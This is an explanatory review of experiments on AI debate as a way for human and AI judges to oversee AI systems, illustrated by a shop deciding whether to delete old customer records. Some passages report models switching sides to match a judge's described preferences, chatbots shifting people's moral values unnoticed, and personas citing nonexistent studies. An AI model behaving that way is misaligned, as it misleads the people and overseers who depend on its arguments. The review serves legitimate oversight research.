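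The same results would give an overall accuracy of about 65% if four out of five judges had started with the correct belief, and about 50% if only one in five had. An organisation will seldom know how many of its judges start with the correct belief. On an obscure technical question, many of the people available to judge may share a plausible misconception.

In the third condition, participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another. Someone convinced by the debate on the 1970s ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues take the score of 58.4% as a sign that what people learn carries over to related claims, which would be useful in a system where one verdict affects many later ones. But the score is not clearly above chance, and the rise from 50.6% does not show that anyone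 changed their mind, because the questions before and after the debate were different.

The claims were hard because they were unfamiliar, and they needed little multi-step reasoning. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. A judge can settle whether a country banned a type of flight by learning one fact, but the same judge could fail to work out why a database will not restore, which may require following a dozen dependent steps.

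### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several people judge better than one. They sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterwards, with no contact between members. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy in the human experiments.

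If votes are weighted in proportion to confidence, one confident judge can outvote two unsure ones. Suppose two judges vote to delete the records, with confidence of 40 and 45, and a third votes to keep them, with confidence of 95. A simple majority deletes the records, but the weighted vote keeps them, by 95 to 85. In the experiment, weighting made little difference, producing the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority.

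Voting helps mostly because judges' mistakes cancel out. Suppose three people are each right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 19.1% of disputes (0.576³), and exactly two are right in another 42.2% (3 × 0.576² × 0.424), so the majority is right about 61% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 57.6% of the time, and the two extra judges don't improve accuracy. Even with independent mistakes, it would take a panel of about 115 such judges for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

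Carro and colleagues sorted the experiment's groups by whether most members had started with the correct general belief. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 86.1% of the groups with a correct majority and 44.4% of those without one. Single judges with the wrong belief had also scored 44.4%, so voting gave little protection against mistakes that members shared.

Discussing the debate afterward did not make people more accurate. In one condition, two to four participants talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Of 127 people, six switched to the right answer during the discussion and seven to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

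The mixed panels put one person in a chat with two AI models. One model had instructions to hold the correct general belief and the other the wrong one, so they agreed in only about a third of the groups. People's accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the chat, a net gain of three people out of 105, which could easily be chance. Because the models usually disagreed, the chat was more like a second debate than a jury. The result is weak evidence of how well people would do alongside AI judges that had reached their own views.

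For the shop, these results favour collecting three separate verdicts over holding a meeting. But that triples the reading time, and three database engineers who learned the same rule of thumb about backups may all apply it to a case where it fails. The shop could not simply use AI judges for the extra verdicts either, because most of those Carro and colleagues tested gained little or nothing from the debates.

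### What a judge's confidence is worth

Holding back a judge's less confident verdicts helps only if most of the mistakes are among them. It worked well in Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates. When they kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 65% remained and 94% of those were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, so about 77% of the verdicts they set aside must have been right.

The same threshold gave a much poorer result on unfamiliar science. Carro and colleagues pooled the answers people gave straight after a debate, whether they judged it alone or went on to discuss it. Of the answers given with confidence of at least 75, 74.0% were correct, compared with 61.3% of all answers. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and kept only 27.6% of the answers. About 56% of the remaining answers were correct.

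If the shop applied the stricter rule to 100 such disputes, it would act on about 28 and get seven of them wrong. It would still need another way to settle the other 72. High confidence is therefore stronger evidence that a verdict is right in some kinds of dispute than in others. A confidence threshold chosen using disputes about what a document contains would be unsafe for disputes that depend on general technical knowledge. Even in the hidden-story debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

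Confidence can also rise without any improvement in judgement. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised average confidence from 58.2 to 67.9. Consultancy, in which people heard only one side, raised it further, from 57.4 to 73.4, while accuracy fell slightly. These people were right less often than those who heard a debate. Anyone who measured only the judges' confidence could conclude that they should drop the opposing sub-agent.

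### Checking an AI's answer without an opponent

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied a related problem, in which a person knows the AI's answer before starting to check it. Two biases are likely in that situation. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes, whether or not that belief came from a machine.

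In one experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they gave an initial probability, saw an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received six research suggestions from GPT-4 per question, intended to help them catch its errors.

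The suggestions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and those who did not were right 74% of the time, not a significant difference. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people who spent around 16 hours on research did no better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without reading it would have done.

Research made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Many treated the lack of a clear contradiction as support. One participant, who couldn't follow a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

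The suggestions were part of the problem. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A model that has misunderstood a question may fail to identify the weak points in its answer. An opposing debater has a reason to look for them, so this result does not carry over directly to debate.

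Recchia and colleagues did not test debate with several turns, but a smaller preliminary experiment included a very short form of debate. In it, 192 people answered questions with help from a GPT-3.5 chat, and half also read a single argument for each answer. Those who only chatted were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the AI on its own, at 75%. Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the AI. The arguments may have kept people from doing worse than the AI, but they did not help people outperform it.

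Recchia and colleagues also knew of no published test in which debate, or any similar method, had made human judges more accurate than consulting an advanced AI that was free to choose its own answer. In the hidden-story experiments, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultants who had to lie half the time. Carro and colleagues found an improvement over what people believed beforehand. Neither result shows that people who judge a debate catch the errors that a usually accurate AI makes.

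A person working with an AI can score higher than either would alone without catching any of the AI's errors. Suppose someone knows the answer to 30% of the questions and accepts the AI's answer on the rest, where it is right 75% of the time. Their combined accuracy is 82.5%. If the questions become so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the score falls to 75%, the same as the AI's alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who chatted with an AI had outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. On the general-knowledge questions, people did worst when they talked to the AI longest, which fits this explanation better than the idea that they caught mistakes through careful questioning.

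A human judge, such as the shop's manager, may therefore read the debate as confirming the AI judge's recommendation if they see the recommendation first. Asking for the manager's verdict before showing the recommendation avoids this, but it does not remove a bias the manager already has, such as a belief that the compliance sub-agent is nearly always right.

### Technical disputes that resemble the experiments

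The shop's sub-agents might disagree about whether last month's backup job covered the customer database. This dispute closely resembles the hidden-story experiments if the answer is in a log, both sub-agents can read all of it, and software confirms their quotations. A dispute over which version of a software library a program uses would be similar. The best available estimate is that a careful person would judge such questions correctly 84% to 88% of the time, or get one in every six to eight wrong. That error rate may be acceptable if the shop can reverse the action, but it is too high for a permanent deletion, where somebody should restore the backup to check what it contains instead of relying on a debate.

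Other disputes depend on general technical knowledge, such as whether a certain kind of storage tape usually remains readable for ten years. The judge has no file to check and may start with a mistaken belief, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. A verdict from one layperson would be weak evidence, and one from three would be only slightly better. The shop can help by making these disputes more like those where the judge has a file to check. For instance, it can let the debaters quote from the manufacturer's test reports and use the same software to check the quotations. The software only confirms that a quotation is genuine, so someone still has to decide whether the report is reliable.

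Some questions need a specialist even when the documents are available. Participants in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues could look up the law or the surgical procedure, but 20 minutes was often not enough for them to see what was wrong with the AI's answer. A dispute over whether a database fault could have silently damaged old records may also need a specialist. A database engineer would probably judge it better than the shop's manager, but these experiments used lay judges, so they do not show how much better or whether a debate would help the engineer.

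None of the experiments resembled a long diagnosis in which several causes interact, and in all of them exactly one of the two answers was guaranteed to be right. In the shop, one sub-agent may blame the decryption key for a failed restoration and the other a damaged file, when the real cause is a change in the database software that neither has noticed. A judge who can only pick a winner will then be wrong, however good the arguments are. The experiments are also a poor guide to how accurately people judge their hundredth dispute of the day. Participants in the study by Carro and colleagues judged one debate each, and those in the study by Khan and colleagues had four weeks to judge 47.

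## Whether people can judge debates on moral and contested questions

In the experiments on technical and factual disputes, researchers could count how often judges were right because they knew the answers. Nobody knows how much a former customer's privacy should count against the shop's ability to account for its past sales, so it is unclear what judging that dispute well would mean. The answer depends on what kind of dispute it is.

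### Three kinds of dispute

| Kind of dispute | Example from the shop | What would make a verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| Contested fact | Do customers ever dispute charges that are more than five years old? | It is true |
| Prediction about what people would endorse | Would most former customers want the shop to delete their records, once they had heard both sides? | It matches the judgement those people would reach |
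| Moral question with no agreed answer | How much should a former customer's privacy count against the shop's duty to account for its sales? | People disagree about the standard itself |

A contested fact has an answer even when people disagree about it for political reasons. A question about what people would endorse also has an answer, though finding it takes more work. The shop could show the debate to 200 former customers, give them a week to think and count their answers. If the judge predicted that most would choose deletion and 130 chose to keep the records, the judge was wrong. Irving and Askell's ideal of a judgement made with unlimited time and knowledge is a more demanding version of this standard, which nobody can fully test.

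Agreement with people's considered judgement is only one possible standard for verdicts on moral questions. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish between what people prefer, what some procedure such as a referendum selects, and what is right. These can differ. For example, most former customers might prefer and vote to let the shop publish the names of people who return too many goods, but doing so could still wrong the people named. Dale and Saad add that natural selection may have shaped some widely shared values, such as favouring one's own group, regardless of whether they are right. Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence that a moral verdict is right than it seems.

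Consistency is a weaker standard than correctness. A manager who deletes old records about customers but keeps similar records about suppliers has to name a relevant difference between them. Checking for consistency exposes some bad verdicts even when nobody knows the right one. But a manager can be consistent and still rule badly, for example by always choosing the cheapest option.

In a fair procedure, the judge hears every affected side, applies the same rules to each and has nothing to gain from the verdict. The shop's manager fails the last condition, because an unanswered complaint costs the shop money. A fair procedure gives the losing side a reason to accept the verdict, even if it is wrong.

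Dale and Saad think the right standard may depend on a system's reach. A personal assistant that affects only its owner can follow the owner's preferences, while a system that could shape humanity's future should not follow any one person's. For cases in between, they suggest combining the preferences of the people with a stake in the outcome. The shop's dispute is an in-between case, so the manager's values alone are not enough to settle it.

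### People with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on contested facts in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

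In each debate, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for "true" and another for "false" over three rounds. Both cited sources, and the judge could question both copies. In consultancy, a single copy defended an answer chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were correct before and after the session, based on 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
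|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven percentage points. After the sessions, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

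The two groups also began with nearly the same accuracy, so a judge's general outlook on COVID-19 did little to predict whether they would misjudge a particular claim. By contrast, in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues on unfamiliar technology, people with the wrong general belief started at only 20.0% accuracy. The COVID-19 study is therefore a less demanding test of whether debate can overcome prejudice than its design suggests.

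Consultancy did badly because people tended to follow the consultant. The study's figures imply that judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer and 37% of the time when it defended the wrong one. Debate's advantage in the study was over a consultant that was right only half the time. If people responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own answer, consultancy would overtake debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time.

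Debate also improved how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

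The researchers then had GPT-4o act as the judge, using a persona for each human judge that described the person's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters could read the persona and 77.3% when they could not. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people (70.1%).

The personas did not make GPT-4o judge much like the people they described. After debates, the persona judges agreed with their human counterparts on 66.1% of claims, but two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% would agree on about 61% even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o may also have known some of the answers already, since it argued both sides as well as judging.

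*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change, which the researchers used to check whether the AI judges' results held beyond COVID-19. These claims are also factual, so an accuracy of 78.5% measures only how often an AI judge picked the answer that experts had established. It is not evidence that the AI can judge moral questions well, and it would not justify letting the same AI decide what the shop owes its former customers.

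### Debaters that know what the judge values

In MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* (2018), the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia said that using debate to teach AI agents human values was arguably "putting the cart before the horse". He objected that the agents might already need a solid grasp of those values before they could argue about them in terms a person understands.

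The best reply comes from a talk Askell gave in the same year. People who cannot write down everything they value can still answer small questions, such as whether they would rather an assistant saved them 20 minutes or 10. In a debate, the debaters look for the small question that matters. In Askell's example, one debater recommends a red road bike and the other a blue bike that costs $100 less. The first points out that the red bike is easier to ride on the local hills, and the buyer realises that this matters more than the money. The debater did not have to know this about the buyer in advance, because over many debates it could try different reasons and learn from the verdicts which ones people find compelling.

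On this view, debaters need only enough understanding to suggest relevant reasons, and the judge decides how much each reason counts. This is a good answer for a system that is being trained on verdicts, but a sub-agent that never trains on them must already have the understanding it needs. The bike is also an easy case because the buyer is the final authority on what the buyer wants, while the shop's manager has no such authority over what former customers are owed.

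AI models have since learned to talk fluently about values. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. This suggests that AI debaters can now produce the kind of reasons a human judge recognises, although a model can sound like a thoughtful person without sharing that person's values.

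A debater that understands the judge's values can also use them to win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested this on moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers asked four models about each of 300 scenarios several times, in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model took a stable position. Each model then read a description of the judge, written to conflict with the model's position, and chose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice.

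When given a description of the judge, the models often switched from their usual position to the one that suited the judge, but they rarely switched without a description. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two GPT models switched more often in debate, so having an opponent did not reliably stop models from switching.

This undermines one advantage of letting debaters choose their answers. If both of the shop's sub-agents learn that the manager dislikes keeping old data, both may argue for deletion. Their agreement would look like evidence for deletion when it only reflected the manager's preference. Assigning sides prevents this, although each sub-agent can still select the reasons the manager is most likely to favor. A simple precaution is to hide the judge's identity and past verdicts from the debaters.

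In the same study, models won more often when they defended their usual positions. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge already favored those positions, which would help the models defending them win regardless of honesty. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective, but it chose the same side of a scenario in 84.5% of simultaneous debates on average, whichever models were arguing. A separate model that compared individual arguments rated those against the debater's usual position as clearer and more relevant.

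The study had no human judges, and its questions had no correct answers, so it could not measure whether debate led to better verdicts.

### Conversations that change moral judgements

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI debates improve human judges' verdicts on moral questions. When Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier work in 2026, they listed only one debate experiment on subjective questions, their own from 2025, which used an AI judge. Tests on factual questions are evidence about moral ones only if skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, which Askell listed as an open question in 2018.

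Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, asked people to assess AI debates about values, but not to decide who won. They compared AI-written debates on 60 topics with human ones from Chinese debating competitions, and sorted the arguments by ten basic values, including security, tradition and achievement. The AI debates appealed to at least as many values as the human debates, but each AI speech focused less on any one value. People rated how clear and how focused the values were, without knowing who had written the debates. A judge may find it harder to see which values conflict when each speech appeals to many.

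There is more evidence on whether a single AI can change people's moral judgements. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version reasoned from strict moral rules, and the other from which choice would produce the most well-being overall. People moved towards the principles of the version they had talked to, and most of the effect remained two weeks later. A second experiment found that such shifts carried over to people's views on public policy.

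In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view if the rating was below the middle of a nine-point scale and for a more lenient one if it was above. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes were still present two weeks later. Extreme ratings often drift towards the middle on their own, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. People found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than one that chatted about neutral topics, so judges may not notice when they have been persuaded.

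In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgement of a trolley dilemma (whether to sacrifice one person to save several) after reading a model's counterarguments. The study did not compare these with counterarguments from people, so it does not show that AI is unusually persuasive. Even a model with no instructions to persuade can have some influence. In a study of 200 adults, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) introduced chatbots as thinking partners for giving advice and found that participants' priorities shifted temporarily towards more personal values.

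Changing one's mind isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model may have made a good point. But in their experiment, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a version of the model, and the version determined which principle gained support. That result is hard to explain if people were simply getting closer to the right answers.

In all these experiments, people talked to one AI with no opponent, as in consultancy. An opponent might cancel the effect, or the judge might drift towards whichever debater argues better. Nobody has tested which happens on moral questions. The results do make it less useful to check a moral verdict by asking the judge again after two weeks. One-sided persuasion can last that long too, so a judge who gives the same verdict may not have considered it carefully. The shop would learn more if its manager wrote down, before reading any arguments, how much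 privacy and accountability should count, and then explained any later change.

### Disagreement that a single verdict hides

An AI judge could avoid some of these problems if it reported how people divide on a question instead of siding with one view. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (ACL 2025), Radharapu, Revel and colleagues found that models often fail to do this when they judge. They collected about 900 questions on which people are likely to disagree, including moral dilemmas, cultural norms and matters of taste. Where they had people's answers, they chose questions that divided people, in most cases with no more than 70% giving the same answer.

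Five models took on different roles and could always give a neutral answer or call a tie. When they answered questions directly, they were often neutral. For example, when asked whether it is better to have many friends or a few close ones, a model might answer that it depends on the person. When the same models compared an argument for each side, they usually picked a winner. On controversial public questions, models were neutral 79 to 96 percentage points less often when comparing two arguments than when answering directly. On moral dilemmas, the drop was 34 to 69 points.

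On moral dilemmas, all five models were still less neutral after a debate than when answering directly, although for one the difference was only three points. The choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of debaters. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, whichever model had argued, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62% to 65%. If a shop replaced one of these judges with the other, most of its close disputes could go from a clear winner to a tie, or the reverse, without any change in its values or its sub-agents.

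Radharapu and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with the spread of human answers. The more consistently a judge favoured one side, the less its verdicts resembled that spread. Suppose 14 of 25 people would allow a risky operation and 11 would forbid it. A judge that rules "allow" every time agrees with the majority, but its verdicts don't show that 44% of people disagreed.

The judges had to say which argument was better, not how many people would agree with it, and one argument can be better made even when people are evenly divided on the question. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer one might estimate the split well if asked directly. The study is still a good reason not to treat an AI judge's verdict as a summary of public opinion. The researchers also note that a developer may want a model to take a firm position on some divisive questions rather than stay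 neutral, for instance because local law has settled them.

### Giving several moral theories a say

A moral parliament takes account of several moral outlooks without first deciding which is correct. In one version, each outlook receives a weight that reflects how much confidence the decision-makers have in it, which philosophers call a credence. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes a simple way to combine them:

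score(x) = Σ c(t) × v(t, x)

Here c(t) is the credence in theory t, v(t, x) is the value of action x under that theory, and the credences add up to 1. The action with the highest score is chosen.

Suppose the shop considers three outlooks. In the first, only overall harm and benefit matter; in the second, privacy is a right; and in the third, the duty to answer for past sales is especially important. One option is to compromise by removing the names from the records but keeping the sums. The ratings below, from 0 to 10, are invented.

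| Action | Harm and benefit (40%) | Right to privacy (35%) | Duty to account (25%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the records | 6 | 9 | 1 | 5.80 |
| Keep the records | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4.20 |
| Remove the names | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.95 |

Removing the names wins even though it is not the top option under any outlook. In a vote among the outlooks, deleting the records would have won. But the result is fragile. If deletion scored 7 instead of 6 under the first outlook, it would win by 6.20 to 5.95. The method also assumes that a 9 for privacy means as much as a 9 for accountability, and there is no agreed way to compare the scales of different moral theories.

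*Accounting for Context* also lets the weights change with the situation. If the shop had no idea how likely a leak was, it might halve the weight of the outlook that depends on predicting harm. The other weights would then have to rise to keep the total at 100%. If they rose in proportion, removing the names would score about 6.3 and deletion about 5.7.

Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI models with different moral outlooks that vote on each action. For example, three copies of a model might represent a utilitarian (who wants the greatest total well-being), a deontologist (who believes in strict moral duties), and a defender of common-sense morality. The parliament acts only if most or all members agree. Dale and Saad reason that an argument clever enough to talk one member out of a sound value will probably not work on all of them. As a test, they suggest giving the members invented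 evidence that the badness of early death is an illusion produced by evolution, then having them vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. If the vote must be unanimous, the parliament passes the test as long as one member votes "no".

Dale and Saad propose this approach but report no results. Copies of one model might share its moral leanings despite their different instructions. Requiring agreement also favours inaction, which is dangerous when waiting does harm, as it can when driving on a highway. In the shop, the member who stresses accountability would block deletion of the records, leaving former customers exposed to a leak.

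In both versions, someone still has to decide which outlooks take part and how much each counts. This moves the value judgement from the verdict to the rules, where people can see it, argue about it and apply it consistently to the next dispute. It would make sense for former customers to have a say in those rules, since the shop bears only part of the risk.

### Using personas to map a dispute

Another approach uses debate to try to show why people disagree, rather than to find a winner. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system in which language models play the members of an ethics committee. Six personas debated four policies for rationing ventilators among COVID-19 patients. After opening statements and rebuttals, they voted in secret. A second panel kept four of the personas but replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian,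 who reasons from strict duties, and a legal specialist.

Both panels voted four to two for the same policy, which ranked patients by their chance of survival and broke ties with a weighted lottery, but different members supported it in each panel. In the first, the intensive-care nurse and the consequentialist, who judges policies by their results, wanted to let doctors move a ventilator to a patient with better prospects. In the second, both switched to the lottery policy after the legal specialist raised the risk of breaking the law. The virtue ethicist left the majority and joined a minority that opposed taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

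A record of only the winning policy would have left all this out. The hospital can learn from the debates that part of the support for the policy depends on a legal claim, which it can ask a lawyer to check. However, two debates are too few to separate the effect of the new members from the randomness of language models. The personas also sometimes cited studies that do not exist. The Uehiro Oxford Institute presents ADEPT as a way to experiment with moral reasoning, not as a source of authoritative answers, and warns that everything depends on the choice of personas.

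*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype that confronts individual users with coherent opposing views to help them understand their own commitments better, without pushing them to agree. Nobody has yet tested whether it works.

In the shop, a panel might include an auditor, a clerk who handles complaints and two former customers, one who fears a leak and one who may still want to dispute a charge. The map would show that the two customers want opposite things done with the same kind of record. So neither the privacy sub-agent nor the compliance sub-agent represents former customers as a whole, which was easy to miss when the dispute had only two sides.

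The shop cannot use the personas to work out how many customers hold each view. In the COVID-19 study, personas built from detailed information about real people still disagreed with those people on about a third of the claims. But the map is a reason to ask former customers directly. The shop could write to them, explain what it holds and why, and let each choose whether to have their record deleted. Many will not reply, and someone will still have to decide what to do with their records.

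## How accurate AI judges are, and what happens when models train against them

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same claims about science and technology that they gave to people. After reading a debate, five commercial models were right between 79% and 96% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people. But most of the models were about as accurate before reading it, so their scores are poor evidence that they can follow an argument. The shop needs a judge that can follow one, because no model learned in training whether the shop's backup works.

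### What AI judges gain from a debate

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was an early broad test of AI judges. It used nine sets of questions, covering reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and college-level problems with pictures. The judges were as strong as the debaters or weaker. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, though Kenton and colleagues concede this is a low bar when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

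Improving on the same judge answering alone is harder. Debate did so when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, but it did no better than letting the judge read the article. Without a hidden article, debate gave the judge little or no advantage.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AIs choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In debate, where a second AI had to oppose the choice, the judge was a little worse at accepting right answers and much better at rejecting wrong ones. A model trained on the consultancy verdicts would therefore risk becoming more confident in its mistakes.

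The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues used newer models and no hidden text. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were correct when judges had no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
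| Gemma-3-4B (a small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. Judging from the percentages, GPT-5.2 got about 11 more verdicts right out of roughly 200, and Claude Sonnet 4 got about 12 more wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but it is still concerning. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and that fall was significant.

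Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. The commercial models had probably read the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn. To create judges with something to learn, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. These judges mostly stayed wrong. After the debate, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who began with the wrong belief had improved from 20.0% to 44.4%.

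That comparison is unfair to the models. They were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons, so a judge that kept its view may have been staying in its assigned role. The persona judges in the COVID-19 study also had assigned beliefs, and they did better than the same model without a persona.

Another possible explanation is that debate works only when the debaters are somewhat stronger than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the small open models may be too weak to assess their arguments. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they kept the debaters the same and changed the judge: without a hidden article, debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. But people did well in the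 newer experiment, even though Carro and colleagues assume that the gap in ability was largest for them. They call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap.

### Panels of AI judges

Adding more copies of an AI judge did not make up for its mistakes. Carro and colleagues built panels of three and seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some copies a true general belief and the rest a false one. The true belief had the majority in half the panels, so always following the majority would give an accuracy of about 50%. After a debate, a simple vote was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven. Weighting votes by confidence gave 55.3% and 62.1%. Neither increase from three to seven judges was statistically significant, and the weighted panel of seven had scored 63.1% before the debate.

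Forcing the three judges to agree lowered accuracy, mainly on panels where most members began with the true belief. Accuracy on those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion. Judges were also more likely to give up a right view than a wrong one. Across the panels of three copies, a lone judge with the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief switched to it 17.7% of the time.

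In panels that mixed models from different developers, by contrast, a judge who was alone in holding the false belief changed its mind more often than one who was alone in holding the true belief. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of the backgrounds.

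This is another reason for the shop to use judges from several developers and never require them to agree. Carro and colleagues did not test whether mixed panels do even better when the judges vote separately.

### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether debate would help a particular judge. In their format, one AI proposes a solution and a second, the critic, says whether it agrees, so neither AI has to argue for something it thinks is false. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the exchange, then rules on whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

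Elasky and colleagues scored judges with macro-F1 because plain accuracy overrates a judge that approves everything. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge handles right solutions and how well it handles wrong ones. If 60% of the solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 60% accurate without catching any mistakes, but its macro-F1 is about 38%.

They also reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the work itself instead of summarising what others said about it.

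| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy | Judge checked the work, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
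| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one. The two conditions were either both present or both absent, so these five pairings can't show which matters more. The gain also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. A simpler prompt cut the larger Qwen pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

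Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they read only that statement or the whole debate. When Elasky and colleagues used a second independent consultant instead of a critic on the programming problems, the judge did no better than with one consultant.

The judges that benefited ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. This is useful if the critic is honest, but a judge that relies on the critic for its accuracy could also adopt the critic's mistakes. The critic in this experiment was not rewarded for winning, whereas a sub-agent in a debate-based runtime has a side to defend.

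### The coding experiment in which debate backfired

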